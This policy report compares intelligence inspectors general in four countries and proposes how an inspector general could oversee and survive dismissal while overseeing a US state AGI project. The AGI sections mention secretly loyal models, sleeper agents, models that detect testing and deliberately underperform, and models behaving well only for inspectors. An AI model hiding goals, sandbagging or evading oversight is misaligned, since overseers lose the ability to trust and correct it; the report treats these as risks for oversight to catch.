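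| United Kingdom | Prime minister, on the joint recommendation of a minister and three chief judges | None | Three years, renewable | By the prime minister after both houses vote for it, or without a vote after bankruptcy or a prison sentence |

### Choosing an inspector

Australia's Labor government created the inspector-general's office in 1986 on the advice of Robert Hope, a judge who had led an inquiry into the intelligence agencies. Dreyfus, a later Labor attorney-general, said the opposition had "real reservations" about the office's effect on the agencies' work. The original law, the Federal Register of Legislation's *Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security No. 101, 1986* (1986), already included the duty to consult the opposition leader. The duty also applies when the attorney-general chooses an acting inspector-general.

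The prime minister has to consult the opposition leader but doesn't have to take the advice. Outsiders can't easily tell how serious the consultation was. In *Appointment of the next Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced that Michael Barnes would serve for five years from April 7, 2026. She said the government had selected him on merit, but she did not mention the opposition.

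The head or deputy head of an Australian intelligence agency also can't become inspector-general, and neither can anyone whose last job was one of those. The ban has no minimum length, according to a digest by the Parliament of Australia, so a former agency head could qualify by taking another job first. It also doesn't cover advisers, so someone like Christopher Fox, who worked for the DNI before becoming IC IG, would have been eligible in Australia.

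Under New Zealand's *Intelligence and Security Act 2017*, an inspector-general can be appointed only on the recommendation of the House of Representatives. The prime minister must first consult a committee that includes the opposition leader and tell the House the outcome. A government with a majority can still get its choice through. The deputy inspector-general is appointed the same way and takes over automatically if the top post falls vacant. When Cheryl Gwyn left to become a judge in 2019, her deputy, Madeleine Laracy, stepped in, according to Scoop's *Resignation of the Inspector-General of Intelligence*. The government therefore could not put an outsider in charge while it looked for a successor.

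### How hard is removal?

Australia's rule looks weaker than New Zealand's because parliament has no vote on removing the inspector-general. The governor-general acts on the government's advice, so in practice ministers would decide whether the inspector-general had misbehaved. An inspector-general who disagreed would probably have to go to court.

Requiring a parliamentary vote to remove an inspector offers little protection if the government controls parliament. New Zealand has a single chamber, in which the prime minister's party and its allies normally have a majority. To remove the inspector-general, they would still have to make an accusation that fits one of the grounds listed in the statute and defend it in public. Britain requires no particular grounds for removal if both houses agree, but the government usually lacks a majority in the House of Lords. A British prime minister might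 find it easier to wait for the commissioner's term to end, since it lasts only three years.

New Zealand's security clearance rule may weaken its inspector-general's protection from removal. The prime minister sets the level of clearance the inspector-general must hold, and the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service, which the inspector-general oversees, assesses candidates for government clearances. If the inspector-general lost the clearance because of the service's advice, the House would have grounds for removal, though it would still have to vote.

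There seems to be no public case of any of the four governments trying to dismiss one of these inspectors. The rules may deter ministers, or no inspector may yet have threatened a minister badly enough to provoke an attempt. New Zealand's rules on pay are also untested. An independent body sets the inspector-general's salary, and the government must pay it without a new vote by parliament. This protects the inspector-general's income but not the rest of the office's budget.

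### Access to secret material

Australia's *Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security Act 1986* gives its inspector-general stronger powers to compel evidence than American IGs have. During an inquiry, the inspector-general can order anyone to produce documents or answer questions under oath, and a person who refuses without a reasonable excuse can go to prison for up to six months. Witnesses can't refuse on the grounds that another secrecy law forbids disclosure or that they might incriminate themselves, although prosecutors generally can't use the answers against them.

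The same section of the Australian act bars officials from withholding a document on the grounds that it contains legal advice to a minister or agency. In the United States, the vice president's counsel refused to show the NSA's IG the legal opinion behind the warrantless surveillance program. An Australian official who did the same during an inquiry would risk prosecution.

New Zealand's inspector-general has a right to any of the agencies' records that he or she considers relevant, so an agency can't withhold a file by arguing that the inquiry doesn't need it. Officials must also answer questions despite any duty of secrecy, although they keep the privileges that witnesses have in court.

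Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires officials to give the commissioner whatever documents and information the commissioner needs for the job, and to help with access to their systems. Canada's review agency has a right to any information held by any federal department, including legal advice, except cabinet confidences, such as records of ministers' discussions. Ministers could use that exception to withhold records from an inquiry into their own decisions.

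Canada's review agency complained in its early annual reports that it could not independently search the records of the Communications Security Establishment, the country's counterpart to the NSA. The IC IG's office has the same difficulty, despite its own legal right to direct access.

The DNI and the secretary of defense can stop an inquiry on national security grounds, but none of the four laws seems to give a minister that power. Australia's inspector-general must, however, tell the responsible minister before starting an inquiry, and normally also tells the agency's head, unless the inquiry is about the head.

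### What parliament gets to read

American IGs must inform Congress. Their Australian counterpart sends inquiry reports to the agency's head and the responsible minister, and can go to the attorney-general and the prime minister if the agency doesn't act. The Australian law's stated purpose is to help ministers oversee the agencies and to help the government assure parliament that someone is examining them.

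The Australian parliament receives an annual report from the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security. The attorney-general may make any deletions he or she considers necessary to protect security, foreign relations, police operations or privacy. The opposition leader gets the full version, and so can tell whether the attorney-general is hiding an embarrassment, but must keep the deleted parts secret. The agencies also check the text. In the *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025), the inspector-general told the attorney-general that each agency had confirmed that the parts about it would not harm security.

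A reform in force since June 4, 2026 brought the office somewhat closer to parliament. The *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Act 2025* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) lets parliament's intelligence committee ask the inspector-general to investigate whether an agency's operations were legal and proper. The inspector-general may decline. If the inquiry goes ahead, the committee gets a written response only after the agency's head agrees that it would not harm security or reveal sensitive operations. If the head does not agree, the inspector-general must tell the committee why it received no response. The inspector-general must also brief the committee at least once a year.

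The Strategist's *Further reforms required for parliamentary oversight of intelligence agencies* describes an eight-year delay in making even these modest changes, and an earlier bill lapsed. The final bill passed both houses on November 27, 2025, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Bill 2025* (2025).

New Zealand discloses more to the public. Its inspector-general must post each inquiry report online, leaving out information that would endanger people, harm security or betray a foreign government's confidence. But a minister can, on similar grounds, issue a certificate forbidding the inspector-general to disclose particular information. Parliament's intelligence committee receives the full report of any inquiry it requested, but the inspector-general needs the agreement of a minister or the prime minister to send it the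 report of any other inquiry. The prime minister can also remove material from the annual report, but must tell the House whether anything is missing, and the opposition leader gets the whole text.

The British prime minister can also cut the commissioner's annual report, after consulting the commissioner, and must tell parliament about any omission. The law doesn't entitle the opposition leader to the full version. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can refer a matter to the commissioner, who decides whether to investigate. The committee has had problems with its own independence because its staff have worked within the Cabinet Office, a department it oversees. The Strategist reports that its chair objected to being "beholden to" such an organisation.

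Canada's review agency removes the secrets from its own annual report after consulting the departments concerned. The prime minister must then present the report to parliament within 15 sitting days. If the agency thinks a department may have broken the law, it sends a report to the responsible minister, who must give a copy to the attorney general.

### Canada abolishes an inspector general

Canada had an inspector general for its Security Intelligence Service from 1984 to 2012. The office had about eight employees and examined the service's operations on the minister's behalf. Each year, the inspector general certified whether the service had acted unlawfully, broken the minister's instructions or used its powers unreasonably. The certificate went to the minister, who passed it to the Security Intelligence Review Committee, an outside body that reported to parliament.

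In 2012 Stephen Harper's Conservative government abolished the inspector general's office through a few clauses in a very long budget bill, which became law that June. Ministers argued that the office duplicated the review committee's work and that closing it would save about C$1 million a year. The review committee took over the annual certificate.

The two bodies did partly duplicate each other, since both reviewed the same service. But the inspector general worked inside the minister's department and could warn the minister privately, while the committee's part-time members reviewed the service from outside. Eva Plunkett, the last inspector general, had retired at the end of 2011, and the government had not replaced her. She thought the closure was a serious loss and doubted the committee could do the same job.

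Canada's inspector general had much weaker job security than the inspectors in the table, but stronger removal rules would not have saved the office, because the government did not have to dismiss anyone to abolish it. The government left the post empty and then asked parliament, where it had a majority, to repeal the section of the law that created it.

In 2019 a Liberal government replaced the review committee itself with the present review agency. This time the change strengthened oversight, because the committee could examine only one service, while the agency can follow a case into any federal department. New Zealand also rewrote its law in 2017, but let the serving inspector-general finish the existing term under the new act. Congress could promise the same in any future reorganization, though a later Congress could break that promise.

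Governments can also limit an inspector's reach without closing the office. In Australia, a regulation decides which work of the Home Affairs department counts as intelligence and so falls under the inspector-general. The Parliament of Australia's *Advisory report on the Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Bill* (2025), written by the committee that examined the bill, calls for a clear definition.

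Neither an American president nor a hostile majority in one chamber can repeal an IG's statute alone. But Congress often puts rules about IGs into large bills that it has to pass. It made the 2022 reforms in the annual defense bill, and it could abolish an office the same way.

### What could the United States copy?

Congress can't require a legislative vote to remove an IG, as New Zealand and Britain do for their inspectors, because the Supreme Court doesn't let it take part in dismissing executive officers. Congress probably can't limit the grounds for dismissing an IG whom the president appoints, either.

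A more promising option is for Congress to require the president to consult the senior minority members of the intelligence committees before nominating an IG. The president would still choose, though his lawyers might object that Congress can't dictate whom he talks to before making a nomination. The Senate could get much the same result without a law by refusing to confirm anyone nominated without consulting the minority. That would require the majority party to delay its own president's nominees, which it did not do in 2025.

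Congress could also adapt Australia's ban on recent agency heads becoming inspector. Congress already sets qualifications for IGs, such as requiring the CIA's IG to have experience in foreign intelligence. A rule against anyone who had recently advised the agency's head would have excluded both Fox and Cheryl Mason, the IG at Veterans Affairs. An overly broad rule would also exclude people like Thomas Monheim, the former DNI lawyer who became IC IG.

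Fixed terms would probably be lawful but would give little protection on their own. The FBI director has a ten-year term, and Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his. A term might make it normal for an IG to stay on under a new president, but it would also let presidents replace an IG whenever a term ended without having to give Congress reasons.

The access rules are the most useful for Congress to copy, and they don't depend on how the Supreme Court treats removals. Congress could list the excuses officials may not use to withhold information, as Australia does, and let the IG decide which records are relevant, as New Zealand does. That would help the CIA's IG and the IC IG, whose right to "all records" rests on wording that the Justice Department found too weak in 2015. Criminal penalties would be less reliable, because the attorney general would decide whether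 to prosecute a colleague. New access rules also wouldn't settle the president's claim to control classified information.

In Australia and New Zealand, the opposition leader may be the only person outside the government who sees the inspector's full annual report. Members of both parties on Congress's intelligence committees already receive IGs' semiannual reports unedited, so Congress has little to learn from these countries about reporting.

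## What would an inspector general for a state AGI project need to see?

An IG for a state AGI project would need access to the AI models and to records of how they were trained, who uses them and what those users ask for. Such a project is a government-run or government-controlled effort to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. IGs already have a legal right to most of these records, but some may never exist, and an IG would need engineers to interpret the rest. The US government has not announced such a project, and most ideas for overseeing one are still proposals.

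### What the government controls now

Private companies build the most capable American models, and the government mostly tests, buys and restricts them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs voluntary tests of companies' most advanced models, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, though FedScoop reported in June 2026 that the center lacked formal authorization from Congress. Commerce also imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Fable, using powers that LawAI says were not designed with such systems in mind. By December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the administration in effect required companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

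The armed forces use these models too. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research group Forethought, cites reports that Anthropic's Claude played a part in the raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and helped with targeting in the war with Iran. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Energy Department's Genesis Mission to train scientific models on data from the national laboratories.

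The IGs of the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments can each examine their own department's part of this work. It is less clear which IG could examine Trump's newest AI body, the "Super Intelligence Force," which he announced on October 4, 2026, to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the DNI, leads the force, but it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). The IC IG could claim jurisdiction through the DNI, but a government lawyer could argue that Clayton runs the force for the White House, which has no IG.

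The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community says its earlier discussions with Congress about the DNI's office adopting AI led to several provisions in the intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2026. None of the projects listed in its March 2026 report is explicitly about AI, though one is a "sensitive inspection" of an undisclosed program. The office is also evaluating whether departments outside the intelligence community can oversee intelligence activities, including whether they can get and protect classified information.

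### The project's legal home

The choice of department would determine which IG had jurisdiction, who could block an inquiry, and whether employees could take an urgent concern to Congress.

| Where the project sits | Main IG | Who could block an inquiry | Could employees use the urgent-concern procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Energy's IG | Apparently nobody | Only in the department's intelligence office |
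| Defense Department, outside its intelligence agencies | The Pentagon's IG | Secretary of defense | Generally no |
| NSA | The NSA's IG | Secretary of defense | Yes |
| CIA | The CIA's IG | CIA director | Yes |
| The DNI's office | IC IG | DNI | Yes |
| A new independent agency | None, until Congress provides one | Whoever Congress names | Only if it counts as an intelligence agency |
| A company under contract | The contracting department's IG | The same official as for the rest of that department | Only if the company works for an intelligence agency |

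The IG would have the most freedom if the project were in the Department of Energy, because the 1978 Act does not seem to let the energy secretary stop an inquiry on national security grounds. But most of the project's employees would have no urgent-concern procedure there. They would have one at an intelligence agency, but only for complaints about an "intelligence activity". Training a general-purpose model might not qualify, and the IC IG's decision on that point is final.

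In one respect, a company would be easier to inspect than a government laboratory, because an IG could subpoena it. But the company may have little to hand over. Forethought reports that government contracts often require AI companies to keep no data about how officials use their models.

Contractors' employees have some protection if they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, doubts this is enough, because experts disagree so much about AI's dangers that an employee might struggle to prove one. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

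### A special inspector general

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests giving the project its own IG. She asks how to make centralized AGI development safer if the government pursues it, without arguing for or against centralization. She thinks that the Pentagon's IG could oversee a project run as a defense contract and that GAO could also audit it, but that neither is likely to have the technical expertise to judge how well the project manages its risks.

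Her models are two "special" inspectors general that Congress created for single programs. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction dates from January 2008, more than six years after the American invasion. The president chose the IG without Senate confirmation, and the law barred State and Defense department officials from blocking the office's audits. The office closed at the end of January 2026, the date Congress had set.

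Congress created the other office in October 2008, in the same law as the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the rescue of banks and other companies during the financial crisis. The Senate confirmed the office's first IG that December, when the Treasury was already handing out the money. The office closed in March 2024, after the last of the rescue programs ended.

A special IG could follow an AGI project across several departments and their contractors, so the choice of legal home would matter less. But the office would need a different rule for when to close than the two earlier offices, which mainly tracked money and closed after most of it was gone. An AGI project's models could stay in use long after the government stopped paying to develop them.

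In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the IG's team would look for weaknesses in the project's safety work, much as a team at Anthropic tries to show how the company's own safety techniques could fail. A separate group would estimate the risk of catastrophe before each major step, such as training a model or first using it inside the project. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would decide whether to proceed.

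The plan has two gaps if the IG is meant to be Congress's informant. Reports of dangerous capabilities would go to the board, senior executive officials, the IG's team and the risk group, but not to Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse also leaves aside the danger that the project will give a few people too much power. An IG could do everything she asks without checking whether the president or the project's director was misusing a model that worked perfectly.

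She also suggests that the IG's team might settle technical disputes between employees and managers. That would be hard to reconcile with the 1978 Act's ban on IGs running programs, because the IG might later have to investigate a decision the team helped make.

### Why documents are not enough

IGs rely heavily on people for information, as the CIA's IG did when he reviewed the agency's interrogations. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that advanced AI could replace many of the employees who might otherwise refuse an order or report it. If models did most of the work, an IG would have fewer witnesses and fewer hotline calls.

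Incriminating documents may not exist either. Forethought imagines the head of an AI company ordering its models to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on until loyal systems control military weapons, and no other human has to know. The loyalty would be in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, where it could be very hard to detect. Researchers have built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them.

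Occasional reviews would also miss a lot. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner interviewed six German officials and found that oversight staff usually step in when something triggers a review, such as a new project, and step back once they have approved it. The researchers argue that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, do too much too often for this to work. Six interviews in ordinary German agencies are thin evidence about a secret American project, but an IG who visited twice a year would have the same problem, because the project could train a model, use it and replace it between visits.

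### What to look at, and for what abuse

Forethought recommends auditing models, their training data and their training code for secret loyalties. It also wants developers to share information about what their models can do, what rules the models follow and how the developers use their computing power. It does not assign this work to an IG, but the table shows what an IG could do with such material.

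| What the IG would need | Abuse it could expose |
|---|---|
| The models' written rules, with earlier drafts and the names of those who approved them | An official makes the models put his or her orders above the law |
| Training data, training code and a record of every training run | Somebody trains a secret loyalty into a model |
| The models themselves, including old versions and any without safeguards | A model passes its official tests but serves one person when it matters |
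| Logs of instructions, and of who gave them | An official uses the models to target political opponents or plan a seizure of power |
| Lists of who can use each model, and where it is running | A few people keep the most capable model for themselves |
| Records of computing power | The project trains or runs a model that its overseers don't know about |
| All test results, including those from abandoned tests | Managers tell Congress that a dangerous model is safe |

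An inspector general (IG) would need more than one kind of evidence. Forethought describes a military that buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule about which comes first. An IG who read the rules would spot the omission, but would have to test the robots to learn what they do when the head of state's orders conflict with the law. A large training run would be hard to hide in computing records, but adding a loyalty to an existing model might take too little computing power to stand out.

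The logs of AI use would probably cause the biggest fight. Forethought proposes that Congress require agencies to log their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records. It also proposes that software automatically report suspicious AI behavior to overseers such as congressional committees. Without a logging requirement, a project could comply with every IG request and still have no record of who told the models to do what. Even if the logs existed, a president could claim executive privilege over his own instructions, as Gabbard's office did over an intelligence report in 2026.

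### Testing models without relying on the project

The IC IG already has to ask people close to its investigations to find records for it, and an AGI project could make this dependence much worse. Managers could give the IG a harmless version of a model and use a different one themselves, so the IG's staff would have to confirm that the files they tested matched those in use. The model might also behave well only for inspectors. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can tell when someone is testing them, and warns that they may deliberately underperform. Investigators would have to compare the test results with logs of the model's real work.

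Nobody could read all those logs, so the IG would probably use AI to search them. Forethought points out that AI systems can be easier to audit than people, because they "think out loud" and create records automatically. But if the IG used the project's own model, they might be relying on a disloyal system to report on itself. A model from another developer would be safer, though it might be less capable. Forethought expects secret loyalties to be hardest to find when a project has a large technological lead over its overseers.

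Security officials would rightly object to giving the IG a separate copy of the models, since a foreign government could try to steal it. The IG's staff could instead work inside the project's data centers, on computers that only they control. Hastings-Woodhouse would give her proposed board the same access to data centers, information and personnel that on-site contractors have, and Congress could give the IG's staff that access too.

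Staff would be hard to find because few people know both auditing and AI, and the project itself might have hired many of the best engineers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from CAISI, independent model-testing groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and the Pentagon's weapons testers. She warns against assuming that any AI researcher is qualified, citing a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

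### Government evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would put government testers inside AI companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19, 2026, and Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The testers would evaluate models before a company used them internally or released them, according to Hashim et al. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed too dangerous. Two rival bills would leave the testing to independent organizations.

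Testing before internal use would be especially valuable in a secret project, which might never release its models to the public. People in the project could misuse a model or lose control of it long before anyone outside knew it existed. An IG with staff permanently on site could learn of each new model before the project started using it.

But the bill's evaluators would regulate private companies. In a state AGI project, the regulator and the project would both answer to the president. Commerce Department evaluators who found something alarming might have to report it to the officials responsible for it. Evaluators who worked for an IG would also have a legal duty to keep Congress informed.

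Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. An IG's office could face a similar delay if Congress created it after the project had begun, because it would have to hire engineers and wait for their security clearances while the project kept training models.

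## How could an inspector general for a state AGI project be protected from dismissal?

Congress probably can't stop a determined president from dismissing the IG of a state AGI project, because most protections for the job are either legally doubtful or easy to get around. But Congress could arrange to receive the IG's findings even after a dismissal. The most promising ways to do this are to have the IG's own deputy take over, to have a second inspector who works for Congress, and to send a file of open findings to the intelligence committees when the IG leaves.

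Advocates have published several of these ideas for IGs in general. Applying them to an AGI project requires some inference, and the idea of a findings file is extrapolated from a weaker rule in current law.

### Notice with reasons

The president must already give Congress detailed reasons 30 days before removing an IG. Courts would probably uphold the duty to give reasons, though they might strike down the waiting period. The rule does little harm, since at worst a president has to keep a bad IG for another month.

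A president can ignore the notice rule, as Trump did in January 2025. After the 2022 act passed, an article on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, had predicted that the act's limits on forced leave would "go a long way" toward protecting the notice period.

A president can also comply without explaining much. When Trump replaced René Rocque, the acting IG at the Education Department, he wrote to Congress that new leadership would better reflect the "changed priorities of my Administration", according to Just Security's *Should Inspectors General be Moved to the Legislative Branch?* That would be a normal reason to replace a policy official, but an IG isn't supposed to share the administration's priorities.

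Requiring 30 days' notice before a dismissal would still help if the president obeyed the rule, because an IG could write up a great deal in that time. It would fail when a president badly wanted to keep something secret.

### For-cause protection

Of the options here, only a law that limits the grounds for dismissal would forbid any dismissals. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, urges Congress in *The Inspector General Caucus Must Stand Up Against Trump's Illegal Firings* to ensure that presidents remove inspectors general "only for legitimate reasons". The House has twice passed for-cause protection.

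The courts would probably strike down protection from dismissal for an IG whom the president appoints. Congress would do better to let the head of the department running the project appoint the IG, and to allow dismissal only for causes such as neglect of duty. Even then, the president might be able to bypass the department head and dismiss the IG himself, a question that *Slaughter* left open. The same uncertainty would apply to an IG appointed by a court, and the Supreme Court would probably be less receptive to that arrangement.

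A president could also dismiss the department head, and then each successor, until one agreed to dismiss the IG. Richard Nixon did much the same in 1973, when the two most senior officials at the Justice Department left rather than dismiss the Watergate special prosecutor, and the third dismissed him. Or the department head could invent a cause for dismissal. An IG who investigates an AGI project routinely handles secrets, so an accusation of mishandling them would be easy to make and hard for outsiders to check.

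The main drawback is that department heads would choose their own investigators without a Senate vote. Congress could require the head to pick from a short list drawn up by other IGs. Presidents choose the Comptroller General, who leads GAO, through a roughly similar process in which a commission of congressional leaders first recommends candidates.

### Succession by the deputy

Trump has mostly followed the 2022 rule on acting IGs, and more closely than the rule on notice. According to Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, whenever he has passed over an IG's deputy in his second term, he seems to have chosen someone who met the act's criteria and to have written to Congress about it. In these letters, he denies that Congress can limit his power to remove officers. Career officials run most of the vacant offices.

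Congress could tighten the rule for an AGI project in three ways:

- **Name dismissal as a trigger.** The present wording doesn't mention it, which leaves room for argument.
- **Make the IG choose a successor on the first day.** The U.S. Code already lets an IG designate a first assistant in writing. If the IG hasn't done so, the principal deputy takes over.
- **Keep the job inside the office.** After a vacancy, the president may bring in a qualified person from any IG's office. But if an IG is on leave and the deputy can't serve, he may choose only from that IG's own staff. Applying this stricter rule to dismissals would leave the inquiry with people who already had access to the project's compartments.

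These changes are inferences from the existing rule, and they should be fairly safe in court because Congress has long regulated temporary appointments. They would not stop the Senate from confirming a permanent IG who was loyal to the president. When Executive Functions reviewed the record, the Senate had confirmed eight of Trump's second-term IG nominees, most of whom had ties to his administration. One of them, Platte Moring at the Pentagon, froze his staff's proposal to evaluate the targeting of American strikes on suspected cocaine-smuggling boats. He wanted to consult the department's leaders first and worried that the review could become "highly political".

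So a deputy might protect an inquiry for months but not for years. The deputy would also lack the standing of a Senate-confirmed IG, and would have just watched the president dismiss the previous one.

### An inspector who works for Congress

Just Security argues for moving IGs out of the executive branch. Congress could put them under a new agency of its own or let GAO coordinate them. The model is the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, serves a single 15-year term and can't be dismissed by the president. President Woodrow Wilson vetoed the first bill to create GAO because he thought presidents should be able to dismiss its head. His successor, Warren Harding, signed the law in 1921.

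The courts would very likely accept a congressional inspector who only gathered information and reported it. But Just Security concedes that by moving to Congress, IGs would lose the ability to open files in an agency's cloud systems without asking anyone to send them, and many would lose the power to carry out search warrants and make arrests. Losing direct access would be especially damaging in an AGI project, where the models and their logs would be the main evidence.

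It would therefore be better to keep an IG inside the project and add a second inspector who works for Congress. Forethought wants Congress to increase GAO's capacity to audit AI in national security. GAO has examined rushed government programs before, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites its 2021 report on Operation Warp Speed, the effort to develop Covid-19 vaccines.

The president's simplest response would be to keep GAO out. Security officials could refuse to admit its staff to the project's compartments, or the president could argue that another branch has no right to be there. Congress should therefore write into the law which data centers, logs and models GAO may see, and have its staff cleared before the project starts. If the president still refused, Congress could withhold the project's money. Just Security recounts a similar case at the Commerce Department, where the IG got access to disputed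 records after Congress threatened the funding of the department's general counsel.

A second inspector would also give more people access to some of the government's most valuable secrets and require the project's engineers to answer two sets of questions.

### Several inspectors general at once

Congress could give two or more IGs authority over the same project, though this would add little protection, since Trump dismissed about 17 IGs in one evening. If the NSA ran the project, for example, both the NSA's IG and the IC IG could investigate, and the president would have to dismiss both to end an inquiry.

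Overlapping jurisdiction would be more useful for keeping copies of findings in more than one office. When an intelligence matter falls to more than one IG, the U.S. Code already requires the one who investigates to send the results to the others. Congress could extend this duty to interim findings, so that another office would know about the problem before the president dismissed anyone. This is another inference from current law, and it would not further limit the president's power to remove an IG.

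Congress would have to let the second IG investigate without permission from the DNI and the agency's head, who now settle disputes over which IG should do so. The arrangement would also duplicate some work, and each IG might assume the other was watching.

### Money that depends on having an inspector general

Congress could bar the project from spending money to train or run its most capable models unless a qualified IG is in office. The president could still dismiss the IG, but that training and use would have to stop until a qualified successor took over. Migrant Insider's *Restoring/Reinforcing the OIG*, a reader's comment on a news site, proposes making an agency's funds depend on a working IG, and this report extends that idea to AGI.

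A rule that stopped the project whenever it had no IG seems to have reasonable legal prospects, though no court has tested one. Just Security's *How Congress Can Regulate Military Promotions After Trump v. Slaughter* argues that *Slaughter* left Congress's other powers untouched, and those include control of federal spending. The Congressional Research Service also points out that Congress can forbid a commission to act when too few of its members are present, and the IG rule would work in a similar way.

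The president's lawyers would reply that Congress was punishing him for using a constitutional power. That argument would be weaker if the condition applied to all vacancies, including those caused by death or resignation, and did not require any particular person to return.

The president could satisfy the condition by appointing an ally, so the definition of "qualified" would have to exclude people who had recently worked for the project or its leaders. The project might also draw money from another account or describe a training run as something else, which only an inspector with access to its computing records could detect.

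This option has the most serious drawbacks. Stopping the project could let a foreign rival get ahead, and some work, such as guarding the models against theft, could never safely stop. Senators who disliked the project could halt it by refusing to confirm an IG. Congress could reduce these risks by exempting security work and letting the deputy count as a qualified IG for 60 days. But a president who expected to install an ally as IG within 60 days could then dismiss the current one without stopping the project.

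### A file that opens when the inspector general leaves

Under the 2022 act, when the president removes an IG or puts one on leave, the acting IG has 15 days to tell Congress about the office's open work. For each investigation, the U.S. Code requires the acting IG to report the type of alleged offense, the quarter the inquiry began, the agency involved, and whether the case is administrative, civil or criminal. For audits and other work, the acting IG must describe the subject and give the start and expected finish dates. The rule doesn't require the acting IG to report what the office has found. The section on the IC IG doesn't include this duty to report open work.

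Congress could require the project's IG to write a fuller account in advance. The IG would update a file every week with the findings so far, the evidence for each and what remained unverified. GAO would keep the file sealed in a secure room and give it to the intelligence committees as soon as the IG left for any reason, without needing approval from the executive branch. If a weekly update did not arrive, GAO would tell the committees. The project would also have to preserve any logs and model versions that the file mentioned, because otherwise it could delete the evidence.

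IGs already have several duties to report to Congress, so this duty should be easier to defend than a limit on dismissal. But since 1977 the executive branch has objected to IGs sending reports to Congress that it has not cleared. In his first term, Trump asserted that the special IG for pandemic spending could not tell Congress about obstruction without "presidential supervision", according to Just Security. A president could order the IG to leave something out of the file, or claim executive privilege over it. An IG might also leave things out from caution, which no rule about delivery can prevent.

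The file would contain accusations that turned out to be wrong, and it could expose employees who talked to the IG. The existing ban on naming whistleblowers without their consent should therefore cover the file. Congress could also let only the Gang of Eight read it at first.

### Which options prevent a dismissal?

The options in the first three rows of the table forbid, delay or discourage a dismissal. The others leave the president free to dismiss the IG but make it harder to keep Congress uninformed.

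| Option | Effect on the dismissal | Would Congress get the findings? | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice with reasons | Delays it by 30 days, if the president complies | Only if the IG uses the time to report | Current law |
| For-cause protection | Forbids it without a listed cause, if the courts agree | Not by itself | POGO and House bills, for IGs in general |
| Spending condition | Makes it expensive | No, but a halt would alert Congress | A reader's comment; the AGI version is inference |
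| Succession by the deputy | None | If the deputy reports them | Current law; the stricter version is inference |
| Congressional inspector | None | If the inspector can get in | Just Security and Forethought |
| Overlapping IGs | The president may have to dismiss more people | If one informed IG keeps the job and reports | Inference from current rules on sharing results |
| Findings file | None | Yes, if the IG has kept it up to date | Inference from the 15-day rule |

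### What a court could order

The IGs whom Trump dismissed in 2025 have failed to win reinstatement. They may still win back pay or a declaration that he broke the law, but Congress would not learn from either remedy what they had been investigating. Their case has already lasted almost 22 months, long enough for an AGI project to train and replace several models.

Congress could ask courts for remedies they grant more readily than reinstatement. A judge may be reluctant to put an official back in charge of an office, but an order to preserve logs or deliver a particular document by a particular date is much less intrusive. The bar on judicial review of the urgent-concern procedure does not extend to the seven-day letter, and a new law could expressly let courts enforce both the letter and the findings file.

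The law would also have to specify who may sue. The dismissed IGs could not show irreparable harm to themselves, but a congressional committee could argue that it had lost information that money can't replace. But courts are often reluctant to decide disputes between Congress and the president, so such a suit might fail.

Congress could also specify that a removal has no legal effect until the notice period ends. This would answer the Justice Department's argument that a dismissal without notice is still valid. The president could still dismiss the IG by giving notice and waiting 30 days, but the IG would have a legal right to the office and its files until then. If the courts upheld for-cause protection, an IG might also win a temporary order to stay in office, as Lisa Cook did at the Federal Reserve.

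### An inspector general dismissed on day 3

Suppose the project belongs to the DNI's office and the IC IG oversees it. On day 1 the IC IG finds logs showing that the models follow secret orders that override their written rules. The IC IG doesn't yet know who gave the orders, but immediately reports the problem to the DNI. On day 3 the IC IG is dismissed.

The table compares present law with two combinations of options. The first, "job protections", combines appointment by the DNI, dismissal only for cause, succession by the deputy, and a spending condition that the deputy can satisfy for 60 days. The second, "guaranteed reporting", combines succession by the deputy, a findings file, and a GAO inspector already working at the project. Under this second combination, the president can dismiss the IC IG at will.

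| Day | Present law | Job protections | Guaranteed reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The IC IG reports the secret orders to the DNI | The same | The same, and the IC IG adds the evidence to the file |
| 3 | The president dismisses the IC IG without notice, and the deputy takes over | The DNI dismisses the IC IG for an alleged security breach, the deputy takes over, and the IC IG sues | The president dismisses the IC IG, the deputy takes over, and GAO releases the file |
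| 4 | The committees may know only that the IC IG has gone | They may also know the alleged breach | Their leaders can read the findings |
| 8 | The DNI must have forwarded the report to the committees | The same | The same, so they can compare the DNI's comments with the file |
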